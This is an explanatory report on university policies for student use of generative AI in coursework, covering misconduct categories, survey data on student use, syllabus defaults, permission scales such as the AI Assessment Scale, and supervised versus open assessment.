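# University Policies on Generative AI in Coursework: Acceptable Use from Choosing a Topic to Feedback on Drafts

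## What a coursework AI policy has to settle

A university's policy on generative AI in coursework sets out how students may use it in work that counts towards a degree, and how the university will check that the work is their own. Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other content in response to a request. Chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are generative AI systems that people use through conversation. AI agents are generative AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, for example by operating a browser or a course website. Universities began writing rules for these tools after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and are still revising those rules.

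### Practice and evidence

Coursework is work that counts towards a course and that students do largely outside an examination room, such as essays, problem sets, laboratory reports, programming projects and take-home papers. Departments set it with learning outcomes in mind, which are statements of what a student should know or be able to do by the end of a course. For example, one outcome of a master's module on research methods at the University of Hertfordshire is the ability to appraise strategies for planning a large research project (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring Student Perception on Gen AI Adoption in Higher Education*).

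Suppose the department tests that outcome with an essay. The result is valid to the degree that it shows how well the student can appraise plans. A good mark is decent evidence of that ability if the student did the reading and weighed one plan against another, but if a chatbot did this work, the mark reflects the chatbot's ability instead.

Students used to learn to handle the material by writing an essay, and the finished text was evidence that they had learned. They could hardly get the text without the practice, short of paying or persuading someone else to write it. MIT (2026), in the report of a committee on AI in teaching, describes problem sets, long written assignments and take-home exams as having this double role, and concludes that AI lowers their value for both teaching and assessment.

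A policy needs to be clear about which of the two losses it is meant to prevent, because either can occur without the other. A student who has a chatbot do an ungraded exercise loses the practice but gets no misleading mark. A student who already knows the subject well and has a chatbot write the graded essay may lose little practice, but the mark no longer shows what that student can write. MIT's committee therefore advises instructors to start with the learning outcome and then ask about AI. Its example is whether most students still need to write complex programs by hand. If they don't, a ban on AI-written code protects very little.

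### Four kinds of misconduct

People often call any forbidden use of AI "plagiarism", which conflates four different offences. Plagiarism is using another's words or ideas without credit, as when a student copies a historian's paragraph without a reference. Unauthorised assistance is help that the assignment's rules did not allow, even if the student credits every source. Misrepresented authorship is handing in someone else's work as one's own, perhaps with that person's consent and for a fee. Fabricating a source means citing one that does not exist, which is an offence even if the student wrote the whole essay unaided.

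AI text doesn't fit well under the first heading. A chatbot usually composes a new passage, so there may be no wronged author and no original to compare with the student's version. Giving credit also doesn't solve the problem. A student who copies a paragraph can fix it with quotation marks and a reference, but adding a note that ChatGPT wrote the whole essay only avoids deception, since the student still hasn't shown any ability to write one.

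Universities classify AI misuse differently. Queen's University's *Academic Integrity Procedures* (2008), which the Canadian university's Senate revised in October 2023 with AI in mind, extend plagiarism to cover work created by "technological assistance". They also add the offence of unauthorised content generation, which means producing academic work, in whole or in part, with human or technological help that is unapproved or undeclared. Contract cheating (outsourcing work to a third party and submitting it as one's own) is listed separately, and fabricated references fall under deception. Quest University's *Academic Integrity Policy* (2025) instead puts AI under unauthorised collaboration, alongside working with other people on an assignment meant for one person. Read literally, that wording applies to a student who asks a chatbot to explain a theorem but not to a group project written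 entirely by an AI system.

An older approach treats a student's name on a piece of work as an assurance that it comes from the student's own thought and study, without help beyond what the student acknowledges. Brown University's *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) cites an academic code that takes this approach. The code covers misrepresented authorship well, whether the real author was a person or an AI tool, but gives less guidance on assistance. Brown's committee recommended updating the codes, noting that some common uses of AI lie on the boundary between a learning aid and a collaborator.

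Of these, the Queen's offence of unauthorised content generation seems the best fit, because it depends on permission and disclosure and does not require a victim. But because the offence is defined by the lack of approval, the university has to tell students clearly what it approves.

### What the tools can do with an assignment

Rules written in 2023 could rely on AI producing bland essays, wrong proofs and code that did not run, but policies can no longer rely on those weaknesses. In August 2026, MIT's committee judged that AI can give credible answers to almost any written assignment in the institute's undergraduate curriculum, including essays, mathematics and science problems, proofs and programming tasks.

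Individual teachers report the same thing from their own courses. Kästner (2026), in *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework assignments*, recalls trying GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on the reading quizzes of a university course around 2021. The model produced passing answers without being given the assigned paper. Five years later, AI agents could do every assignment in Kästner's upper-level course on building software around machine learning. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework*, reports that language models can complete most of the assignments in an introductory AI course.

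Agents go further than chatbots, since the student no longer has to copy questions in and answers out. 404 Media's *What’s the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework* reports that the Modern Language Association, an organization of language and literature scholars, warned in October 2025 that browsers with built-in agents could complete assignments on course websites without the student. By August 2026, some American students were handing whole online courses to agents, according to a New York Times story summarized in Chinese in Sina's *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026).

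The Korea Daily's *AI cheating agent* (2026) describes Silent Student, a service from a Wyoming startup that does students' coursework for $11.99 to $49.99 a month. The student logs in to a school account through the app and picks a course, and the software finds the assignments and enters the answers. On Canvas, a widely used course website, it also writes essays and submits them once the student approves. In the company's demonstration, the agent read a chemistry graph, solved circuit diagrams and submitted a mock assignment in 3 minutes and 33 seconds, scoring 8 out of 8. Phillip Dawson of Monash University, who has studied digital cheating for over a decade, is unsure whether universities can block such services.

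In a statement on agents, Queen's University treats handing coursework to one as contract cheating, even in a course that permits generative AI. The university reasons that a chatbot user still decides what to ask, how to revise and what to submit, while a student who delegates to an agent has no contact with what the assignment was meant to teach. The distinction is less sharp than that suggests, because someone who pastes a question into a chatbot and submits the answer also makes few decisions. But the rule is useful because it stops a student from arguing that "AI permitted" in a syllabus covered sending an agent to take the course. Queen's acknowledges that the analogy to contract cheating is limited, since misconduct procedures assume offences that leave evidence, and work by an agent usually leaves none that an instructor could find in the submission.

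### What students use it for

The best yearly figures on student use come from a survey that the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, has run since 2024 with sponsorship from Kortext, which sells digital textbooks and study tools. For *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), the polling company Savanta questioned 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025. Of these, 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from 88% in the 2025 edition and 53% in the 2024 edition (Freeman, 2025, *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*).

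The 94% figure counts everyone who had ever done at least one of nine things, several of which many instructors would welcome, so it is not a rate of cheating. Two of the nine were added in this edition, which may account for part of the latest rise. The breakdown is more useful for anyone drafting a rule. The table gives the answers Stephenson and Armstrong collected, with the share of students who thought each use acceptable.

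| Use of generative AI for assessed work | Have done it | Think it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarising a relevant article | 49% | 50% |
| Suggesting ideas for research | 40% | 46% |
| Structuring thoughts | 39% | 43% |
| Searching the internet | 36% | 39% |
| Generating text, then editing it before including it | 25% | 23% |
| Generating text, then editing it with a digital tool | 17% | 22% |
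| Generating visual aids, audio or other media | 13% | 18% |
| Including AI-generated text directly | 12% | 15% |

About five students ask for an explanation for every one who pastes in text. But pasting is growing quickly, with 3% admitting to it in the first edition and 8% in the second. The true figure is probably higher than the reported 12%, because the survey asks students to report something that may be misconduct, and Singh and colleagues found signs that students are not fully candid about AI-assisted writing. The uses in the rows between explanation and pasting are the hardest to write a policy for. A policy that allows explanation and forbids pasting doesn't cover the quarter of students who generate a passage and then rework it.

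Even uses of AI that look harmless need thought. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, surveyed students at Middlebury College, a liberal arts college in Vermont, between December 2024 and February 2025. They also asked instructors and undergraduates from elsewhere to judge, task by task, whether AI works with the student or does the work instead. The two most common uses among students who used AI were explaining concepts (85.1%), which most of those judging saw as working with the student, and summarising texts (79.1%), which most saw as doing the student's work. Neither use puts AI text into the essay. Whether a summary matters depends on whether reading hard texts is among the learning outcomes.

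Students are divided on how good AI output is. In the HEPI survey, 42% agreed that AI content would get a good grade in their subject, but only 25% of arts and humanities students did. That lower figure is a poor reason to leave essay subjects unchanged, given what MIT's committee found some months later.

### From bans to redesigned assessment

Some universities banned AI tools in 2023 and classed their use as misconduct, as Singh and colleagues recount. That same year, the Russell Group, an association of research-intensive British universities, argued for bringing the tools into teaching. Queen's decided against a ban because the tools were everywhere, their use was hard to detect and they might do some good. By 2024 it offered instructors three ready-made syllabus statements: AI permitted with citation, permitted with citation in named assignments only, or not permitted. Finer gradings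 followed elsewhere, such as the AI Assessment Scale, which sorts assignments by how much AI use they allow. MIT's committee offers four sample policies, one of which makes AI use compulsory. Pisan's course went from a policy that did not mention AI in 2023 to one that required it in 2026.

Graded permissions don't stop students who work alone at home from ignoring them. Students at Middlebury rated themselves 39 percentage points less likely to use AI under an explicit prohibition than under free use, so rules probably have some effect, though the figure reflects stated intentions rather than behaviour. Universities and instructors have therefore turned their attention to the assignments themselves. Queen's now asks instructors to consider whether unsupervised online work should count towards a grade, and the University of Sydney divides assessment into two lanes, one supervised and one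 open. MIT's committee favours oral exams, portfolios and home assignments followed by a conversation in class. Kästner no longer uses work done at home to test understanding and relies instead on exams, meetings with teaching assistants and a video demonstration. In the HEPI survey, 65% of students agreed that their assessment had changed a lot because of AI. However, Kästner concedes that parts of the new design go against the evidence on good teaching, and MIT's committee warns that giving more weight to timed work in class gives students less reason to put effort into the long, difficult assignments from which they learn most.

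### The questions to answer

Redesign does not make written rules unnecessary, because most courses will keep some work that students do unsupervised. At present many of the rules are unclear or missing. At Middlebury 19% of students found the AI rules in their courses unclear, and Brown University (2026) acknowledges that many of its syllabuses do not set adequate expectations. MIT's *AI use policy and resources for instructors* (2026) passes on its committee's advice that every class should have a prominently posted policy, in an easily understood format, with a reason attached. Whoever drafts one has to answer the following:

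1. Who sets the rule (the university, the department or the instructor), and what applies when the instructor has said nothing?
2. How much AI use does each assignment allow, and is there enough supervision for a limit to hold?
3. What may a student do at each stage, from choosing a topic and finding sources through drafting, translation and correction to getting feedback on a draft?
4. Which learning outcomes of the discipline change those answers, for instance where reading, coding or writing in a foreign language is itself the skill under test?
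5. What must a student declare, in how much detail, and does an honest declaration protect the student?
6. What will count as evidence that the work is the student's own, and what part, if any, may AI detectors play, given that Queen's advises its staff against them?
7. When an instructor suspects a breach, which offence is it, who decides, and on what proof?
8. Which tools may students give their work and personal data to, who pays for them, and what happens when a disabled student's approved accommodation includes AI?

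## Who sets the rule and what the default is

Rules on a student's use of AI in an essay can come from the university, the faculty or department, the instructor, and the instructions for that assignment. The student needs a single answer, and problems arise when these rules conflict or when none of them covers the use in question.

### What each layer can decide

Only the university can decide what counts as an offence, how to investigate one, and which tools are safe for student data, because these have to work the same way in every course. It is badly placed to decide whether students may have a chatbot outline an essay, because that depends on whether the course is teaching them to plan one. In an interview published in August by Brown University (2026), Michael Littman, Brown's associate provost for AI, argued that a single campus-wide policy on which uses suit which class would be very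 hard to write.

Departments can consider more than one course when setting AI rules. If second-year modules assume that students can read code unaided, the department has a reason to restrict AI in first-year programming, whoever teaches it. It can also stop two sections of the same course from having opposite rules. The University of British Columbia (UBC) policy *Content and Distribution of Course Syllabi* lets faculties and departments add their own statements to syllabuses. Similarly, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Syllabus Language*, from UBC's Centre for Teaching, Learning and Technology, treats student use of AI as a decision for the course or the programme.

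The instructor knows the learning outcomes best and usually writes both the syllabus and the assignments. *Syllabus statements on GenAI usage* (2026), guidance for UBC's Okanagan campus, puts overall expectations in the syllabus and specifics in the assignment instructions. An instructor might want students to write a reading response without AI but use AI on a later project, and a one-line rule in the syllabus would be wrong for one of those assignments.

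Yeshiva University's *Undergraduate Artificial Intelligence in Teaching and Learning Policy* (2026) sets out such a division of labour for the New York university's three undergraduate colleges and leaves the graduate schools to write their own standards. The provost's office owns the policy and keeps the list of approved tools. A standing committee with faculty and student members reviews the policy at least once a year, with an extra midyear review in each of the first two years. Instructors choose how much AI each assignment allows, using a shared five-step scale. The August 2026 text leaves the effective date blank, so it is more useful as a detailed model than as evidence of how such a policy performs.

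### Which rule prevails

A UBC syllabus may not contradict university policy, which takes precedence if the two conflict, while at Yeshiva the instructor's stated course policy controls where it differs from the colleges' document. The two universities are closer on whether students may use AI, because UBC's syllabus policy requires only that the syllabus address AI. An instructor can comply by banning it or by requiring it.

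The difference matters more for rules that don't concern which uses of AI are permitted. Yeshiva's document also bars misconduct findings based on an AI detector alone and prohibits staff from entering student work into consumer chatbots. Read literally, the override would let a syllabus set those protections aside, which is almost certainly not the intention. A drafter can avoid this by limiting the override to which uses an assignment allows.

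A policy also needs a rule for when the syllabus and the assignment sheet disagree. The natural rule is that the assignment sheet takes precedence, because the instructor wrote it with that task in mind. But a student who relied on the syllabus in good faith shouldn't face a misconduct charge over the instructor's inconsistency.

Rules can also change during a term. UBC instructors normally have to provide the syllabus within the first week of class. If they make a material change after the last day on which students can drop the course without a "W" on their transcript, they must explain the reason to the class and issue a revised, dated syllabus. A student who thinks the change is harmful can raise it with the instructor, then the head of department, then the dean. An instructor who allowed AI in September and withdrew permission in November, halfway through a project, would presumably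 have to explain the change and reissue the syllabus.

### When the syllabus is silent

Suppose a student asks a chatbot to outline an essay, and neither the syllabus nor the assignment mentions AI.

Under Yeshiva's policy this is misconduct. If nobody has stated a rule, students may not use AI, even for outlining, brainstorming, summarising a reading or translating. Spellcheck, short autocomplete suggestions in a word processor and AI summaries that appear unasked in search results normally don't count as AI use. The student could have asked first, since the policy protects good-faith questions. If the instructor hadn't replied by the deadline, the student would have had to follow the strictest reasonable reading of the rules and note the question in the submission.

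Brandeis University's *Section 4. Maintenance of Academic Integrity* has the same default, which fits its other rules, since students also need explicit permission to work with each other. But many students may not know about it. The Justice's *As Brandeis clarifies its generative AI policies, some questions remain among students* (2026) describes a survey that the student newspaper ran in September, a month after the dean's office had emailed students about the revised rules. Of 31 respondents, only 42% knew that they needed written permission. The other 58% thought that they could use AI to some degree, or that they could use it unless the professor forbade it. Most (71%) knew that the integrity policy contained rules on AI but had not read it. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but the misunderstanding is plausible because the default forbids things that students do routinely,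 such as asking for an explanation of a concept while working on an assignment.

The University of Sydney (2024) adopted the opposite default for the first semester of 2025. Students could use AI in any assessment other than exams and in-semester tests, unless teaching staff excluded it. The student with the outline would have done nothing wrong there if they acknowledged the help. Adam Bridgeman, the pro vice-chancellor for educational innovation, defended the change by arguing that AI could complete any take-home assessment to a high level and that a blanket ban was neither practical nor enforceable. The weakness of this default is that an instructor who forgets to write an exclusion has to accept essays written with AI. The default was also temporary, because Sydney planned to tie permission to supervision from the second semester.

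The University of Iowa has no single university-wide policy on when students may use AI for coursework. It refers students to the syllabus, the assignment instructions and the instructor, and warns that unauthorised use may be misconduct. It also says students are responsible for doing their own work unless AI use has been authorised. That leans towards prohibition, but it doesn't settle whether an essay built on a chatbot's outline is still the student's own work. This ambiguity also makes it hard for an instructor to pursue a case, since, as Littman said of Brown, it is very difficult to hold students to a standard that nobody has articulated.

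When an instructor doesn't state a rule on AI, the consequences depend on the default. If the default is prohibition, a student who guessed wrong may face a misconduct charge. If it is permission, the mark may be a poor measure of what the student can do. If there is no default, the student and instructor argue about the rule after the work is in. A few sentences in the syllabus could prevent any of these problems, which is the argument for requiring instructors to include them.

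### Making the statement compulsory

Since 1 September 2026, UBC has required every syllabus, except those for graduate thesis courses, to state whether and how students may use generative AI in the work they submit. The University of Minnesota's *Syllabus Requirements Policy changes* describes a similar requirement from July 2026. Both universities let instructors choose the rule. UBC's teaching centre recommends that the statement cover which uses are acceptable and when, the reasons for the rule, and how students should disclose their use of AI. It also advises instructors to limit the statement to assessed work, because many students already use chatbots to study.

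Universities that require instructors to include an AI statement still need a default rule. UBC's syllabus policy sets no default for courses whose instructors omit the statement, and a statement may not cover every use of AI. One of UBC Okanagan's samples rules out using AI to "complete or substantially generate submitted work", so a student who wants to use it for an outline has to guess whether that is allowed or ask.

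*From Caution to Adoption* (Sabourin, 2026) tracks what instructors did under such a requirement at St. John Fisher University, a small private university in Rochester, New York, over five semesters and more than 3,300 syllabuses. In 2023 the university gave instructors a fixed text and a choice of three statements that prohibited, permitted or required AI. Even where AI was permitted, students had to email the instructor their plans and wait for approval. Because one label per course proved too crude, from autumn 2024 instructors had to describe what they required, allowed and prohibited at the assignment level, so one course could fall into all three categories.

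Instructors hand in their syllabuses each semester. Several coders compared each syllabus with the university's wording and recorded which categories it contained.

| Share of syllabuses | Autumn 2023 | Spring 2024 | Autumn 2024 | Spring 2025 | Autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI prohibited for at least some work | 57% | 52% | 52% | 52% | 59% |
| AI prohibited, no other category | 57% | 52% | 32% | 34% | 23% |
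| AI permitted for at least some work | 40% | 45% | 63% | 62% | 71% |
| AI required for at least some work | 3% | 3% | 5% | 4% | 8% |

Sabourin emphasises the second row, where blanket bans fell from 57% to 23%. A large part of that fall came in autumn 2024, when the form first let instructors tick more than one category, so the new form probably explains some of it. But it can't explain the later drop from 34% to 23% within a year. Instructors at Fisher still prohibited AI about as often as before (first row), but more and more of them did so for particular assignments. This is good evidence that a policy should let the rule vary by assignment.

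The number of courses requiring AI rose from 14 to 79, but Sabourin had many more syllabuses by then, and the share rose from 3% to 8%. The number of syllabuses with no AI policy fell from 107 to 23. However, 107 is also the difference between the number of course sections and the number of syllabuses collected that semester, so it may include syllabuses that never arrived. Sabourin, an administrator at Fisher, also points out that the counts can't show instructors' reasons. They also don't show whether students followed the rules.

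### Brown's undecided baseline

Brown University had no such requirement, and more than half of the syllabuses it audited had no AI policy. Its *GAITL Report and Next Steps for GenAI* (2026) summarises the audit, in which the committee and the university's data scientists used language models to review nearly 3,000 syllabuses from 2023–24 and 2024–25. The policies that did exist ranged from complete integration of AI to total prohibition. The proportion without a policy may have changed since then.

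The committee's first recommendation was that the university publish baseline rules. Departments would set their own standards where their expectations diverge from the baseline, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *University report finds split AI adoption patterns, concerns of risks* (2026). Brown has not yet accepted this. It has asked a second, larger committee to consult faculty, staff and students in autumn 2026 on "if, and how" to pursue an institution-wide default, according to Brown University's *Committees and Reports* (2026). In the meantime, instructors have sample statements and a Brown web tool that assembles a policy from 18 possible prohibitions and 19 permitted uses.

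The main argument against a baseline at Brown is academic freedom. The provost, Francis Doyle, says faculty have "full agency" to set their own policies. Brown's curriculum also has few compulsory paths, which makes it harder to plan when students will encounter AI and when they will work without it. But the students who gave the committee feedback wanted structured institutional policies.

Some of this disagreement may come from the word "baseline", which can mean either a minimum rule or a default. A minimum rule binds every instructor, and academic freedom is a serious objection to it. A default applies only until an instructor writes something else, so instructors can still decide for themselves, and students have a rule to follow in the half of Brown's courses that don't state one. Brown's documents use "baseline" and "default" almost interchangeably, which makes the consultation harder.

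### One course under two rules

If one rule clearly led to better learning, that would be a reason to impose it on everyone. In *Allowing Generative AI in Class*, Rojas, Rong and Bloomfield (2025) compared two such rules at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Rojas taught two sections of an antitrust economics course on the same days with the same slides, assignments and exams. In one section, 29 students could use AI if they disclosed it, and half of the first lecture trained them to use it for brainstorming, revising and summarising. In the other, 28 students could not use AI and got the same amount of advice on studying without it. The AI section met in the afternoon, when students had tended to do slightly worse in the past. Both sections sat two midterms on paper, without notes or devices.

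The researchers found no detectable effect on exam scores or final grades. The AI section scored 5.3 points higher on the first midterm, but the gap shrank to 1.6 after they adjusted for earlier grades and student background. On the second midterm, the same adjustment turned a 1.4-point lead into a 2.0-point deficit. The AI section scored about 17 points higher, after adjustment, on questions that students answered live in class with an electronic clicker. Its students also reported better attendance and slightly less work outside class (4.6 hours a week against 5.1). In UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn’t. Their Exam Scores Were the Same*, Rojas concludes that AI helped students learn more efficiently, not that they learned more, and recommends permitting it with explicit instruction and disclosure.

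With 57 students, finding no detectable effect is weak evidence that there was none. The standard error on the first midterm was 2.7 points, so the adjusted result is compatible with anything from a loss of about four points to a gain of about seven. The researchers did not assign students to sections at random, and half of the non-AI section were transfer students, compared with a quarter of the AI section. The clicker result may be partly due to class time, since one class met at 10 a.m. and the other at 1 p.m. Permission, training and disclosure were also combined, so nobody can tell which of them mattered.

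Homework scores were high in both sections, and Rojas and colleagues think students in both probably used AI on the homework, whatever the policy. The experiment therefore compares two announced rules, and actual AI use may have differed little between the sections. It gives a university little reason to overrule instructors in either direction.

### Five courses, five rules

When instructors set the rules, students may have a different AI policy in each course, and they can break a rule by mixing them up. In The Justice's survey, 77% of respondents said that AI policies differed across their courses. Nick Burleson, a Brown undergraduate, told The Brown Daily Herald that "nobody has a clue of what to do and everybody has different opinions".

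One rule for all five would be wrong for some of them, and students don't necessarily want it. In *Students just need to know where they stand on AI*, Otley (2026), education officer of the students' union at Manchester Metropolitan University, accepts that disciplines need different approaches. Otley objects to unexplained variation, because it makes the rules feel arbitrary. MIT's committee heard a similar complaint from students, who were troubled by a lack of justification as well as a lack of clarity and consistency, sometimes within a single subject.

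A university can reduce much of the confusion while leaving the decisions to instructors. It can define its terms, so that "AI permitted" doesn't mean outlining in one course and writing whole paragraphs in another. It can also specify where the rule appears and require a reason for it. Fisher does part of this by putting the university's text and the instructor's choices together in the syllabus.

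Fisher's text also suggests a better default than a plain yes or no. Since 2024 it has allowed all students, in every course, to use AI on their own to study, explore course topics and brainstorm. Instructors set the rules for assignments. The text doesn't cover assignments for which an instructor sets no rule, but a drafter could close that gap by requiring students to get written permission before any AI-generated material goes into submitted work. Students whose syllabus doesn't mention AI could then do roughly what the Brandeis students already thought they could do without permission, which was to brainstorm, do research, find sources and check spelling.

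Yeshiva's policy rejects this split on the principle that preparatory work is part of the assignment. That is right for a course that assesses planning. But a default only governs courses whose instructors have written no rule of their own, and an instructor who cares whether students plan their own essays has a good reason to write one.

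## Levels of permission, or supervised and open work

If an instructor writes only "AI permitted," students can't tell whether a chatbot may draft a paragraph. Universities have two main ways of being more exact. Some use a scale of numbered levels of permission, each allowing certain uses of AI in an assignment. Others divide assignments by supervision. In a secure assessment, staff supervise students closely enough to prevent or control their use of AI. In an open assessment, students work unsupervised and staff can't control it.

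### The AI Assessment Scale and Yeshiva's levels

The AI Assessment Scale (AIAS) grew out of discussions at Edith Cowan University in Australia in early 2023 about the need for options beyond banning or allowing AI. Leon Furze, an Australian educator, wrote the first version, and three academics in Vietnam and Singapore helped adapt it for higher education. *Navigating the generative AI era* (Perkins, Furze and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a practical tool that universities could adopt quickly. By September 2025, hundreds of schools and universities were using it, according to *How (not) to use the AIAS* (Furze, 2025).

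The scale's creators revised it in 2024, but some institutions still use the old version. The table shows both versions alongside the levels that Yeshiva University adopted for its undergraduates. The revised wording comes from *The AI Assessment Scale* (Perkins, Furze and colleagues, 2024).

| Step | 2023 scale | Revised scale | Yeshiva |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Level 1: no AI | Level 1: no AI, in a controlled environment | UG 0: no AI |
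| Second | Level 2: AI for ideas and structure, with no AI content in the final submission | Level 2: AI for brainstorming, outlining and initial research | UG 1: AI corrects grammar, vocabulary and spelling in text the student has already written |
| Third | Level 3: AI improves the student's own text, and the student attaches the original | Level 3: AI helps with drafting, feedback and refinement, and the student evaluates and modifies the output | UG 2: AI for brainstorming, outlining and clarifying concepts, but not for anything submitted |
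| Fourth | Level 4: AI completes specified parts, which the student cites and evaluates | Level 4: AI may complete any part, under the student's direction | UG 3: AI helps draft or substantially shape the submission |
| Fifth | Level 5: AI throughout, with no need to mark which content is AI-generated | Level 5: students and instructors design new uses of AI together | UG 4: the assignment itself requires AI |

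In *The AI Assessment Scale Revisited*, Perkins, Roe and Furze (2024) explain that they moved drafting down to Level 3 because they no longer believed anyone could limit students working at home to editing. They also dropped the attached original because nobody could verify that the student had written it. Level 1 now requires supervision, and their example is a handwritten exercise in a supervised room. An instructor who follows the revised scale therefore can't set a take-home essay at "no AI".

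The first version of the scale ran from red at Level 1 through shades of amber to green at Level 5. Critics pointed out that red suggests a ban and green suggests success, whereas the scale's creators hold that no level is better than another. Furze, in *Updating the AI Assessment Scale*, adds that partially sighted people can find a colour gradient hard to read. Traffic-light colours also imply that someone can enforce the limits, which Furze came to think impossible because detection tools are so unreliable and AI has become so common. Perkins and colleagues still see a case for the colours with younger pupils, or in small classes where teachers can supervise the work.

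The revision made the scale more realistic but less useful as a rulebook. In 2023, Level 2 allowed no AI content in the final submission. The revised version allows students to plan with AI and says the submission should show how they developed their ideas, but it no longer forbids AI-written passages. A university that copied this into its misconduct rules would struggle to say what a Level 2 student had done wrong by pasting in an AI-written paragraph. Yeshiva's wording works better as a misconduct rule because it explicitly bars students at UG 2 from using AI to "generate anything you submit".

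### Different orders for the same tasks

The scales also differ in which kind of help they allow at a lower level. The next table gives the lowest level at which a student may use AI for each task.

| Task | 2023 scale | Revised scale | Yeshiva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (brainstorming, outlining) | Level 2 | Level 2 | UG 2 |
| Editing (correcting the student's own text) | Level 3 | Level 3 | UG 1 |
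| Drafting passages | Level 4 for specified parts, Level 5 freely | Level 3 | UG 3 |

A student who has written an essay alone and wants a chatbot to correct the verb endings may use one at Yeshiva's first level above a ban. Both versions of the AI Assessment Scale allow this one level higher, after planning. The order is reversed for outlining, which both versions of the scale allow at the first level above a ban and Yeshiva allows at the second. Even levels the same number of steps above a ban may differ in what they permit. A student at Yeshiva's UG 2 may use AI for both outlining and correction, because each level includes the ones below it unless the instructor says otherwise. The 2023 scale doesn't say whether its levels accumulate, so a student at Level 3 could reasonably wonder whether brainstorming was still allowed.

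Neither order is right for every course. Yeshiva's order, which treats an outline as more help than a corrected comma, suits a history essay. In a course on writing in a foreign language, the instructor may be assessing verb endings, and help with ideas may matter much less. A numbered scale ranks the tasks the same way for every course, but their importance depends on the learning outcome. Furze also reports that some people misread the numbered levels as percentages of permitted AI text.

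A university can still use levels as a shared vocabulary, but the assignment sheet should also name the permitted tasks. "Level 2" alone would mean different things to students at two universities, and perhaps to two students in the same class.

### The pilot at British University Vietnam

Early evidence on the scale comes from a pilot of its 2023 version at British University Vietnam, a private university with about 2,500 students, most of whom speak English as a second language. Furze, Perkins and colleagues (2024) report on the pilot in *The AI Assessment Scale (AIAS) in action*. The four researchers had created the 2023 version, and two of them worked at the university.

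The university banned AI in written work in January 2023 and switched on an AI detector. Staff reported suspicious work based on the detector's results and their own judgement, and misconduct panels then reviewed it and questioned the students. The university soon imposed hundreds of penalties. It designed its version of the scale in August and launched it in October, with training for staff and a campaign to inform students. It approved assignments for release only if they complied with the scale. Level 1 was only for exams, assessments set by professional bodies and live demonstrations. Level 3, which then meant editing, became the usual level for take-home work because it required the least redesign.

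| Semester starting | Submissions | All misconduct cases | AI-related cases | AI-related cases per 100 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 1,722 | 145 | 112 | 6.5 |
| April 2023 | 5,255 | 99 | 86 | 1.6 |
| July 2023 | 1,576 | 7 | 4 | 0.25 |
| October 2023 (scale launched) | 3,996 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| January 2024 | 4,159 | 24 | 4 | 0.1 |

Almost all of the fall came before the scale's launch. The rate had dropped from 6.5 to 0.25 by the July semester, a drop that Furze and colleagues attribute to students' growing awareness of the penalties. The scale can have contributed only to the small remaining decline.

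Even that decline is hard to interpret, because the university changed what it counted. From October, many assignments allowed AI use that had been misconduct under the ban. If a student went beyond the permitted level, staff could lower the mark without reporting a case. Furze and colleagues also accept that some students may have moved to forms of cheating that are harder to detect. Because there was no control group, they call it speculative to credit the scale alone for the decline. Perkins and colleagues are less careful, writing that studies have shown the scale reduces misconduct, although they also ask for more validation.

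Average grades rose by 5.9% between October 2022 and October 2023, and module pass rates by 33.3%. AI may have helped students get past language barriers, as Furze and colleagues suggest, but marks would also rise if chatbots were doing more of the work. To tell these explanations apart, the university would have needed to test the same learning outcomes under supervision, ideally with some courses using the scale and others not. The pilot does show that a university can bring in a scale across all its courses within a few months if it controls the release of assignments centrally.

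### Sydney's two lanes

The University of Sydney's *Sydney Assessment Framework* puts every assessment in one of two lanes. The secure lane contains exams, in-semester tests, supervised tasks in class, and placements. The open lane contains nearly everything else, including essays, data analysis, presentations and theses.

In secure assessments, the examiner may forbid AI, limit it or allow it, and can enforce that choice because the work is supervised. The split between supervised and open work is therefore not the same as a split between "no AI" and "full AI". For example, an architecture student might use an image generator in a mock client meeting, supervised by the assessor, if the degree aims to teach that skill.

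Under the framework, AI use in open assessments "cannot be banned, restricted, or controlled". This is a rule for staff as well as a statement of fact, so an instructor may not set a take-home essay and allow AI only for brainstorming. The University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* rules out scales and traffic-light systems for such work. It suggests treating AI uses as a menu from which students may pick anything, while staff explain which choices are better for learning.

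Sydney still wants to give marks for open work, because students put more effort into work that counts. It argues that students who let AI do everything will fail the secure assessments later. This is a reasonable incentive if the secure assessments test the same abilities and students can't pass without them. However, the university plans secure assessments mainly for whole degrees or majors, partly because supervision is expensive and intrusive. One model it suggests is a compulsory supervised task at the end of each year. A first-year student who skipped the thinking in March might then not find out until November how much it had set back their learning.

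Much of the work would stay in the open lane. In 2024, Sydney's students made over 2.2 million assessment submissions and sat about 287,000 exams and in-semester tests.

### Whether instructions can protect validity

In *Talk is cheap*, Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025) give the theoretical case for relying on supervision and task design instead of levels. Discursive changes to assessment, in their terms, alter only what staff tell students, so they work only if students understand the instructions and choose to follow them. Structural changes alter the task itself, so they work whether or not students comply. Traffic lights, the AI Assessment Scale and compulsory declarations of AI use are all discursive by this definition.

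Moving an essay into a supervised room is a structural change. *Universities' (and teachers') cheap talk on generative AI and assessment* (2025), an economics blog post, quotes other examples from Corbin and colleagues. Students might discuss their developing ideas live before handing in an essay, or an instructor might design later tasks that build on each student's earlier work.

Their main claim is that discursive changes create an "enforcement illusion". A label on an assignment looks like a control, so staff keep trusting the marks, although nothing stops students from ignoring the label. In *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes*, Carrigan (2026), who has run a large master's programme, divides the case against such labels into three assumptions behind them: that students understand the labels, that students comply voluntarily, and that staff can check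 whether they do.

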